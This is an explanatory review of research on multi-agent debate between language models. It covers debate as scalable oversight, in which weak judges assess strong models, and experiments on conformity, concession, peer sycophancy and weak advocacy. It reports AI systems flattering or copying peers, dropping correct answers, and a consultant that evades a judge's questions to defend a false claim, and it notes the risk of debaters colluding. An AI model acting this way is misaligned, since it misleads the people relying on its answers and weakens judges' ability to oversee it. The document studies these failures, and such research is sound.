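# Why language models asked to oppose each other concede, conform or argue weakly

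## Two kinds of debate between language models, and what opposition is for

In debate methods, several language models, or several copies of one model, work on the same question and read what the others write about it. Some researchers use debate to get a better answer than a single model gives. Others use it to help a *judge* (the person or model that reads the arguments and decides) with questions whose answers the judge cannot check directly. Both uses depend on models that really oppose each other. Since 2023, researchers have found models drifting to a shared answer, giving way to opponents, or arguing weakly for their assigned side.

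A question from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, can show how the methods work: is the cystic duct the same as the common bile duct? The answer is no. The cystic duct leads out of the gallbladder and joins the common hepatic duct to form the common bile duct. Anyone who has the article can settle the question from one sentence.

### One question in two designs

In a *free-answer debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Suppose three copies of a model receive the cystic duct question. Each writes an answer and its reasoning without seeing the others'. Two write that the ducts are separate and one writes that they are the same. The experimenter then copies the other two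 answers into each model's prompt and asks it to update its response, using them as advice. All three write again, perhaps for several rounds, and the experimenter finally takes the answer they agree on, or a majority vote. No judge reads the arguments, and no model is assigned a side. A change of answer between rounds is a *flip*, which may be from wrong to correct, correct to wrong, or one wrong answer to another.

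In an *assigned-side debate*, the experimenter tells each model which answer to defend before a judge, regardless of what it would have answered on its own. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this format for the cystic duct question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, as the debaters. Only the debaters could read the article. Each debater's prompt included the answer to defend and a statement that the model had already confirmed it would defend it. Each debater wrote private notes, then an argument of at most 150 words.

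The copy defending the false answer quoted the article's sentence on how the common bile duct forms, and inferred that the cystic duct is part of it and therefore the same thing. The other copy quoted the same sentence as proof that the ducts are separate structures. A program compared the quotations with the article and showed the judge whether they matched word for word. The copy defending the false answer had left out some words, so the program marked its quotation as unverified. In the standard format, such a debate lasts three rounds. Each debater is prompted to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. The judge then chooses an answer using only the transcript.

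### What the opponent supplies

"A constituent part" sounds plausible to a judge who doesn't have the article, and the judge may never think of the question that would expose the slip. The opponent has the article and a reason to check it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built the original proposal on this asymmetry. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a new fact. If Bob had not replied, the judge would have rejected Bali because of an objection Bob could have answered, and nothing in the transcript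 would have shown that he could have answered it.

Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob says y, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. A judge who hears only Alice can establish that some convincing statement exists, ∃x H(q, x) = 1. A two-step debate is meant to establish that Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. The judge sees only one reply and treats it as the best available, which is justified only if Bob really searched for the best. Irving and colleagues show that, with enough alternating steps and optimal play on both sides, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. With a single agent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

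Their example of counting primes can be used to calculate how often a false claim survives when the opponent makes no effort. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob names the faulty part, and they continue until they reach a single number that the judge can test. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes twenty halvings. If Bob instead names halves at random, and Alice's error always sits in just one of the two, he picks the right half with probability one half at each step and reaches the error about once in a million debates. The false total would almost always stand, even though the transcript would still contain twenty challenges and twenty answers.

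Irving and colleagues saw that the method depended on this. They considered rewarding both agents whenever both act honestly, but objected that the agents could then collude on false statements that sound consistent. They also worried that training could cycle. Both agents might learn to be honest and, with no lies to practice on, forget how to point them out. One agent could then go back to lying and win for a while.

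*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy*, a comparison condition that measures what an opponent contributes by removing the opponent. A single person or model argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one consultant had to argue that a program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. Its prompt described winning, "not absolute honesty", as the primary objective. When the judge asked for the program, the player and a source, the consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and said that records from the period are hard to find. The judge took the evasion as a sign that the claim was false. The judge had to think of the right question without help, which judges often fail to do. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation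 as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, which used human consultants, arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

When people did the arguing in that experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar gap for human judges who heard AI systems argue about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at 60.0%, slightly below the 61.4% they started with. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only from an advocate for the wrong answer. Some of debate's advantage may also come from hearing two cases rather than from rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves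 Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects by comparing debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate replies to the other, so any further gain from debate comes from rebuttal.

### Who chooses the side

In the 2018 proposal, which includes the heading "No one is forced to lie", players choose what to argue for and may choose the same thing. Irving and colleagues did not want to reward any agent for fooling a human. Two agents who both answer that the ducts are separate break no rule, and they compete to tell the judge the most useful truth. The game does penalize changing answers partway through. If Alice argues for Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

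Their own experiment nevertheless fixed the sides. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of it. One program had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They reasoned that if an honest player beats any liar, an agent free to choose would do best to be honest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. With debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name one false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the debate. Holding each side to a declared position therefore accounted for a good part of the honest side's advantage. For a planned version with human players, the proposal recommends assigning sides at random, because both players might otherwise be honest "purely out of inclination".

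Later experiments with language models mostly kept assigning sides to the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, as Kenton and colleagues also did. Because the experimenters know which answer is right, they can count how often the debater defending it wins. Even in the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, where one debater defends the answer that the model picks when asked directly, the opponent has to defend whatever answer remains. Language models in these studies regularly have to make the best case for something they would deny if asked, which the 2018 proposal did not require of its players. A model's *prior belief* is the answer it gives consistently to a direct question before any debate.

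### Four failures of opposition

*Conformity* means adopting an answer because peers hold it, even if they give no argument for it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, show a model the same wrong answer from seven peers and count how often it switches to that answer from the one it gave alone. Counting every change of answer would be weaker evidence of conformity, since a model may also correct its own mistake on a second reading.

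*Concession* means giving up or softening a defended position in reply to an opponent, and it takes only one opponent. The copy of Gemini on the false side would have conceded if it had admitted in round two that the ducts are distinct. Accepting a fact is not in itself a concession, and both copies accepted the article's sentence about the ducts while arguing over what followed from it.

*Peer sycophancy* is agreement with another model beyond what its arguments warrant. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. An observer can identify conformity and concession from the answers alone, but must also assess the model's reasons to identify sycophancy. A model that drops a correct answer because a clever but misleading argument persuaded it has conceded without being sycophantic.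 Sycophancy can also lead to a correct answer, as when a model copies a peer's correct answer without thinking. Yao and colleagues therefore have another model rate whether each new answer reflects independent reasoning or echoes a peer, so the accuracy of their measure depends on that model's judgment.

*Weak advocacy* is arguing an assigned side with less force than the model could bring, and it includes hedging, refusing and switching sides. It can occur without an opponent. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, separates it from sycophancy because sycophancy is a response to outside pressure, while a model may fail to keep to an assigned stance without such pressure. The definition is hard to apply because a poor case for a false answer may be the best one available. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, false sides will look weaker even when the debater argues as well as it can.

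Whether giving way is a fault depends on the design of the debate. In a free-answer debate, the model that confused the ducts should change its answer once it reads a correct explanation. If no model ever changed its answer, the debate would amount to a vote. Yao and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating readiness to agree as purely harmful, since it also lets a model adopt a correct answer from a peer. Giving way is harmful when a model abandons a correct answer or agrees without a reason.

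When debaters are assigned sides, conceding defeats the purpose of the debate, even if it brings the debater closer to the truth. If the debater with the correct answer concedes, the judge hears both sides support the wrong answer. If the other debater concedes, the judge will probably decide correctly this time, but only by trusting the concession, which is no easier to verify than the model's original answer for a judge who can't check that answer.

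### Why training might weaken opposition

The usual suspected cause of all four failures is *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. If raters tend to prefer responses that match what the user already believes, the reward model can learn that "agreement is good", as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) puts it, and further training strengthens the language model's tendency to agree. There is some evidence that raters have this preference. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and a measurable tendency in human preference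 data to favour responses that match the user's views over accurate ones.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) extends the argument to debates between models, on the view that RLHF penalises confrontational or dissenting text. Du and colleagues had made a similar guess in passing. Weak advocacy may instead come from RLHF's training for honesty. Kenton and colleagues used models trained with RLHF for honesty, among other qualities, and note that this may hamper a debater who has to defend a falsehood. They suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

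The idea that RLHF causes these failures is so far a hypothesis, and it combines two claims, one about training for agreeableness and one about training for honesty. Raters reward agreement with a user, but it is an open question whether the habit extends to another model whose answer appears in the prompt. When a model has the correct answer in a free-answer debate, training for honesty should make it keep that answer, while training for agreeableness should make it give the answer up. If RLHF is the cause, models that have not gone through it should conform and concede less, and should argue false sides with more conviction. If they fail just as often, the explanation must lie elsewhere, in uncertainty about the answer, the weakness of the case for a falsehood, or a prompt that asks a model to treat its peers' answers as advice.

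## Why debating models end up with the same answer

Early work on free-answer debate treated agreement between the models as a good result. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. In the first round, one copy of the model guessed at the number of rubies and answered 225, while another worked out 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, because it still miscounted the emeralds. In the third round it changed to 595, but its reply only stated that it agreed with the other copy and included no new calculation, so a reader can't tell whether it had found its own mistake.

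### Early gains and a missing comparison

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which debated for two rounds on about a hundred questions per task. On sums with six numbers, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8% for the group after debate. It also rose from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. A majority vote over three first answers, with no debate, reached 69.0% on the sums and 81.0% on GSM8K. Debate's advantage over voting was therefore large on the sums but about the size of the margin of error on GSM8K. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have achieved.

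The copies almost always settled on a single answer, and Du and colleagues describe them as relatively "agreeable". Debates lasted longer and produced better final answers when the prompt encouraged each copy to trust its own solution. The speed of agreement also depended on how sure the model was. A copy was hard to talk out of a fact that many copies had stated independently, but when their first answers differed, they soon moved to a shared one. The shared answer was sometimes wrong, and the copies still affirmed it confidently.

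A debate also lets each copy reconsider its answer. When Du and colleagues had a single copy reconsider alone, its accuracy rose to 72.1% on the sums and fell to 75.0% on GSM8K. They did not test several copies that each reconsider alone and then vote, so debate's advantage over the first vote could come entirely from reconsidering, rather than from seeing the peers' answers.

### Two formal accounts of convergence

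Once most of the models in a debate give the same answer, the minority tends to conform to it, whether or not it is correct. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) gives this summary of a result from *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024), which calls the effect a "tyranny of the majority". Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they are likely to make the same mistakes and can start out with a wrong majority. Estornell and Liu also conclude from their analysis that a group of models with different abilities should debate better.

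Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, conclude instead that debate does not change the average chance of a correct answer. In their mathematical model, each agent (one copy of a language model in the debate) holds a weight α⁽ᵏ⁾ for each of K possible answers and gives answer k with probability α⁽ᵏ⁾/Σⱼα⁽ʲ⁾. After each round, the agent counts how many of the agents it can see, including itself, gave each answer. It adds these counts cₜ to its weights, so that αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + cₜ.

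Suppose there are two possible answers and five agents, each starting with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that each answers correctly with probability 0.6. If three of the five are correct, which is the average outcome, the weights become 6 and 4 and the probability stays at 0.6. If all five are correct, the weights become 8 and 2 and the probability rises to 0.8. If only one is correct, the weights become 4 and 6 and the probability falls to 0.4. Averaged over every possible first round, the probability is still 0.6. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*, and the central theorem of Choi and colleagues is that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale.

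The agents in this example agree more after the exchange but are no more accurate. Two of them give the same answer 52% of the time before the exchange and 54.4% of the time after one round. A majority vote of the five is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 66.7% afterwards. The vote gets slightly worse because a majority corrects individual errors only if the agents err independently, and they have now all read the same five answers.

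Choi and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often a vote without debate succeeds. If Δ is the gap in probability between the correct answer and its nearest rival, and there are N agents with N > K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

This probability approaches 1 as the group grows, even if the correct answer is only slightly more likely than the others. In the example above, Δ is 0.2 and the bound applies only to groups of more than 50, so Choi and colleagues provide a separate analysis for small groups. Both results assume that the agents start with the same beliefs, and the bound also assumes that the correct answer is the most likely. If a wrong answer is the most likely, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

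The theorem depends most on the assumption that agents count their peers' answers and ignore the reasons given for them. Under that assumption, a good argument sways an agent no more than a bad one, although debate is meant to give good arguments more effect. The theorem therefore describes what debate achieves when arguments make no difference, and experiments are needed to show how close real models come to that.

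In experiments by Choi and colleagues, five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, answered seven sets of questions. On average across the sets, a single copy of Qwen was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of debate reached 73.8%, and a vote over the copies' first answers reached 76.9%. For Llama the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Extra rounds of debate lowered accuracy, from an average of 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five when every copy of Qwen read all the others' answers. Debate did slightly better than voting on some sets, such as medical questions with Qwen. Voting had its largest advantage in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% by vote and 67% after three rounds of debate. A fall that large would be surprising if gains and losses cancelled out, so either the exchange of answers or the repeated attempts must have done harm on those sums.

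### Correct answers lost in debate

Wynn and colleagues tested whether mixing models of different ability helps, as Estornell and Liu's theory predicts. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. Some groups used three copies of one model, and the rest combined different models. The groups answered questions from MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For each group, Wynn and colleagues compared a majority vote over the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

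Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The worst case was one Llama with two copies of Mistral on MMLU, which went from 40.0% to 28.0%. Adding one copy of Mistral to two of GPT-4o-mini turned a small gain on MMLU into a small loss. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, and some mixed groups improved, including a group with one of each model that rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. The evidence contradicts the idea that diversity helps as a general rule, but doesn't establish that it is harmful.

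Models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is partly because a model that starts with three-quarters of its answers correct has three times as many correct answers to change as wrong ones to fix. The fall in group accuracy is stronger evidence of harm, because it reflects the net effect of changes in both directions. But Wynn and colleagues did not test models reconsidering alone, so some of the harmful changes may have happened without peer influence.

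Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models were being sycophantic towards each other and tried to counter this with an incentive. Survey researchers have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when correct answers earn them money, so they told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The prompt did not significantly reduce flips from correct to wrong answers, and in many cases these became more frequent. One possible explanation is that the models were already trying to answer correctly, and a payoff does not help a model recognise the correct answer. A model that is unsure of its answer may reasonably treat disagreement from two peers as evidence that it is wrong.

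### Reconsidering with and without peers

*The Cost of Consensus* includes the comparison missing from the earlier work. Teams of ten copies of a small open model answered each question in three rounds, then voted. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence between rounds, with a warning that they might be wrong. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In another condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which tested whether a longer prompt alone could change the results. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger, less common numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, labelled MMLU-Hard.

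| Questions | Model | One copy, first answer | Self-correction, then vote | Unrelated reasoning, then vote | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
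| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen did much better with debate than with a single first answer, but slightly worse than with self-correction. Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

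*The Cost of Consensus* attributes the losses to conformity, "contextual fragility" and "consensus collapse". It measures conformity as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers, and reports a rate of 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. That cannot be the share of all agents who switched, because an average of 87.2% of each team already agreed on one answer before any exchange. The only baseline is the condition with unrelated reasoning, where the rate was about 25%, as expected by chance with four options. The experimenters do not report how often agents who reconsidered alone arrived at the most common answer.

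The peers' effect is clearer from levels of agreement, which were higher after debate than after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, 81.7% of Qwen's agents agreed on the most common answer after self-correction and 90.1% after debate. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the figures were 46.5% and 67.6%. Starting with more varied answers hardly affected final agreement. When the experimenters made Qwen's output more random, initial agreement on GSM-Hard fell from 58.4% to 49.5%, but agreement after debate was 82.5%, compared with 83.5% at the original setting. In a preliminary test with a larger Qwen model, of 32 billion parameters, agreement after debate was even higher, at 96.5%, compared with 79.3% after self-correction, and debate was again less accurate than self-correction.

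Contextual fragility means that the added text disrupts correct reasoning. The clearest case is Ministral on GSM-Hard. Its agents abandoned a correct answer 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' responses, and agreement within the team fell from 55.2% under self-correction to 42.3%, so the agents were not converging. Adding reasoning about unrelated problems also lowered the team's accuracy, though by less, which suggests that some of the damage came from the extra text and not from the peers' opinions.

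In consensus collapse, the vote discards a correct answer that at least one agent gave. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, at least one agent had the correct answer after debate in 69.3% of cases, but the vote was right in only 45.0%, a gap of 24.3 points. This is weak evidence against debate, because the gap under self-correction was 41.7 points. When ten agents don't read one another's answers, they spread their choices over the four options, and one of them will often be right by luck. Ministral's first-round answers on GSM-Hard are stronger evidence. In 100 cases, the team succeeded through self-correction but failed through debate, and in 56 of those, most of the agents had been correct before the debate began.

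### Which flips count as conformity

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how peers affect individual answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these had complete records, which gives 5,200 agent-question pairs (five per question).

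For every pair, Hao and colleagues ran three separate second rounds from the same first answer. Each prompt included the question, the agent's previous answer without its reasoning, and an instruction to reconsider. One version added nothing else (self-reflection), one added the four peers' answers, and one added the peers' answers and reasoning. The agent changed its answer in 37.0% of cases with no peers, 46.9% with the peers' answers, and 50.6% with their answers and reasoning.

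The version with peers' answers produced 2,436 flips, but only 960 were *strict conformity*, in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. In another 1,342 cases, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer. In the remaining 134, it kept its answer alone but, after seeing its peers' answers, moved to one that none of them had given. A researcher who had run only the version with peers' answers might have attributed all the flips to conformity and so overcounted it by a factor of about two and a half.

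Subtracting one flip rate from the other understates how often peers cause changes, because peers also prevent them. Of the 1,923 agents that changed their answer alone, 581 kept it when they saw their peers' answers. These opposite effects partly cancel in the difference of ten percentage points between the two conditions. Hao and colleagues instead divide the 960 cases by the 3,277 in which the agent was stable alone, which gives a strict-conformity rate of 29.3%.

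This figure may still be too high. Agents counted as stable if they kept their answer after reconsidering it once, but GPT-4o's answers vary even when the prompt is identical. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, pairs of identical first-round calls disagreed 22.4% of the time. Some of the 960 agents would probably have changed their answer on another attempt without peers, and the new answer could have matched a peer's by chance. Repeating the self-reflection condition for the stable agents would show how many change their answer without peers.

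The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. When Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answers on GPQA-Diamond, it changed 8.8% of them if asked to answer again and 16.7% if asked to "reconsider". Some of the apparent instability is therefore a response to the suggestion that the answer may be wrong, and the usual debate prompt contains the same suggestion.

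Another experiment shows more directly that peers' answers themselves can change a model's answer. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had first answered wrongly and varied only the answers attributed to four peers. The model ended with the correct answer 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct and 89.2% when three were.

### Whether conformity helps or harms

The direction of each change matters as much as its source. The table divides the changes in the main experiment by what prompted them.

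| What prompted the change | Total | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers, after staying stable alone (strict conformity) | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning, after resisting their answers alone | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Strict conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong, and it would have corrected more if more of the wrong agents had had a correct peer. Of the 1,811 stable agents that began with a wrong answer, 891 had no peer with the correct one, so conforming could not have helped them. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong agents that had at least one correct peer with agents that began correct, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When shown only their peers' answers, 33.1% of these wrong agents adopted the correct answer,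 and 24.4% of the correct agents adopted a wrong one. GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to follow correct peers than wrong ones, contrary to the assumption that agents merely count answers.

This advantage did not carry over to the group's decision. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% at the start to 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after agents read their peers' reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, majority votes were right 76.22% of the time at the start and 77.35% of the time under both self-reflection and full reasoning. Compared with self-reflection, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 majority votes and made 107 others wrong. Individual gains can fail to improve the group's accuracy because many corrections don't change the vote. If three of five agents are already right, correcting the other two leaves the group's answer the same. Exchanging reasoning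 also used 57% more tokens than self-reflection.

The two other models in the study behaved very differently from GPT-4o, so none of GPT-4o's rates can be assumed to hold for language models in general. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions and changed 11.9% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Copies of Qwen3-Plus disagreed on 337 and changed 74.1% of their answers alone, but only 47.8% after seeing their peers' answers. Even so, about 39% of the Qwen3-Plus agents that kept their answers when alone switched to a peer's answer after seeing it, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek. In both models, conformity corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, but there were too few cases to tell whether it helped or hurt overall.

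The models also responded differently to a peer's reasons. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave each model a single peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that never addressed the question, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. For DeepSeek the rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. The generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. The false explanation persuaded both models more often than the generic text did, and the same was true for Qwen3-Plus.

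The levels themselves are too high to apply to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. They also told each model that it had previously given the correct answer, which GPT-4o had done in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the same wrong answer as the peer, so adopting the peer's answer may have meant returning to its original one.

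Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful conformity by prompting agents to change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason it was wrong, not merely because others had chosen differently. They first tested the prompt on the fifth of agents most at risk of giving way, among those that had started with the correct answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. In this group, the share that switched to a peer's wrong answer fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. However, agents can't be selected this way when the correct answer is unknown.

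For a realistic test, they ranked all 5,200 pairs using only information available before the exchange, such as how many peers shared the agent's answer and how confident the agent was. They then applied the prompt to the top fifth. Switches from correct to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, switches from wrong to correct by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The ranking predicted fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer but much less well which would be harmed by it, so the prompt discouraged agents from giving up wrong answers as well as correct ones.

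## How group size and identity make a model give up its answer

Peers in a free-answer debate usually give reasons as well as answers, so a model that changes its answer may have found an argument convincing. To study the influence of the peers themselves, researchers have adapted an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran on people in 1951. Asch showed each participant a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Seven to nine actors, posing as fellow participants, answered aloud first, and on some trials they all named a line that was obviously wrong. Soffer and colleagues report that participants gave the actors' wrong answer on about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the correct answer instead, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

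In the version for language models, a model first answers a question alone. The experimenter then asks the same question in a new prompt that includes answers from several invented peers. Writing these answers in advance lets the experimenter vary the peers' number, agreement and names separately. The peers usually give no reasons for their answers.

### Unanimous peers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, gave small open models between one and nine peers who all stated the same wrong answer. For factual questions, they kept only the ones the model had answered correctly on its own, and they counted a response as conformity only if it matched the peers' answer. Llama-3-8B conformed more as the number of peers grew. When the peers gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead, adding more peers hardly affected the model's accuracy, so the group conversation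 alone doesn't explain the increase in conformity.

The models gave up their answers more often when they were less sure. Across 57 MMLU subjects, Llama's conformity correlated at −0.777 with its accuracy, so it tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate. In those subjects, more of its correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, which it had little basis for defending.

Part of the effect may come from repeating the same answer in the prompt. In another test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the peers' separate answers with one sentence stating that all earlier participants had chosen the same option. Conformity fell, although the prompt still contained the same information.

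They also found that, in all four model families, models trained only to predict text conformed more than versions trained further to follow instructions. One would expect the opposite if RLHF caused conformity, but the comparison is indirect. Instruction training doesn't always include RLHF, and a model trained only to predict text may be especially likely to copy a repeated answer.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested eleven models on 3,299 difficult reasoning questions. Six peers answered before the model did. The peers were all correct in one condition and all wrong in another. In a third, they answered five earlier questions correctly and then got the last one wrong. The table gives results for seven of the models.

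| Model | Errors corrected, correct peers | Correct answers lost, wrong peers | Correct answers lost, wrong peers who had been right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 70.9% | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

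Larger models generally gave up fewer correct answers, but they also accepted fewer corrections. *Resistance* is the rate at which a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is the rate at which it replaces a wrong answer with its peers' correct one. Qwen2-7B followed its peers whether they were right or wrong, so it had almost no resistance and almost complete receptivity. Llama3.1-70B resisted wrong peers over 90% of the time but accepted only 12.0% of corrections. Llama3.1-405B was about as resistant and more than twice as receptive, so a model can be more receptive without being much less resistant.

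The peers' record mattered most for Llama3-70B, which lost three times as many correct answers when the peers had been right before. Nobody told the model that the peers' earlier answers were correct, so it had to infer this from the questions. The three smallest models lost slightly fewer correct answers when the peers had been right before.

Weng and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the peers answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Llama3-70B then gave wrong answers to 69.9% of the questions it had solved alone. They include this figure in their "conformity rate", but a model that rejects its peers' correct answer is not conforming. The rate counts any correct answer that becomes wrong, even if no peer gave the new answer, so it measures disruption by the peers more broadly. Some of the answers might also have changed without the peers, as Hao and colleagues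 found with GPT-4o.

### One dissenter, or several

Asch's participants mostly stopped conforming once a single actor gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues tested whether such an *ally* also makes language models conform less. They used twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions, including a text version of Asch's task that drew the lines as rows of equals signs. They kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly alone. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average, well below the rate for Asch's participants. The researchers then replaced some of the seven wrong peers with allies.

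| Models | No allies | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 4 billion parameters) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Large (27 billion or more) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Small, reasoning before answering | 14.3% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.9% |

In the large models, conformity fell from the first ally onwards. In the small ones, the first two allies made little difference, the third reduced conformity considerably, and the fourth, which made correct answers outnumber wrong ones by four to three, almost ended it. Soffer and colleagues conclude that the small and medium models behave as if they count which answer has the majority, and drop the wrong answer once it is outnumbered rather than once somebody disputes it.

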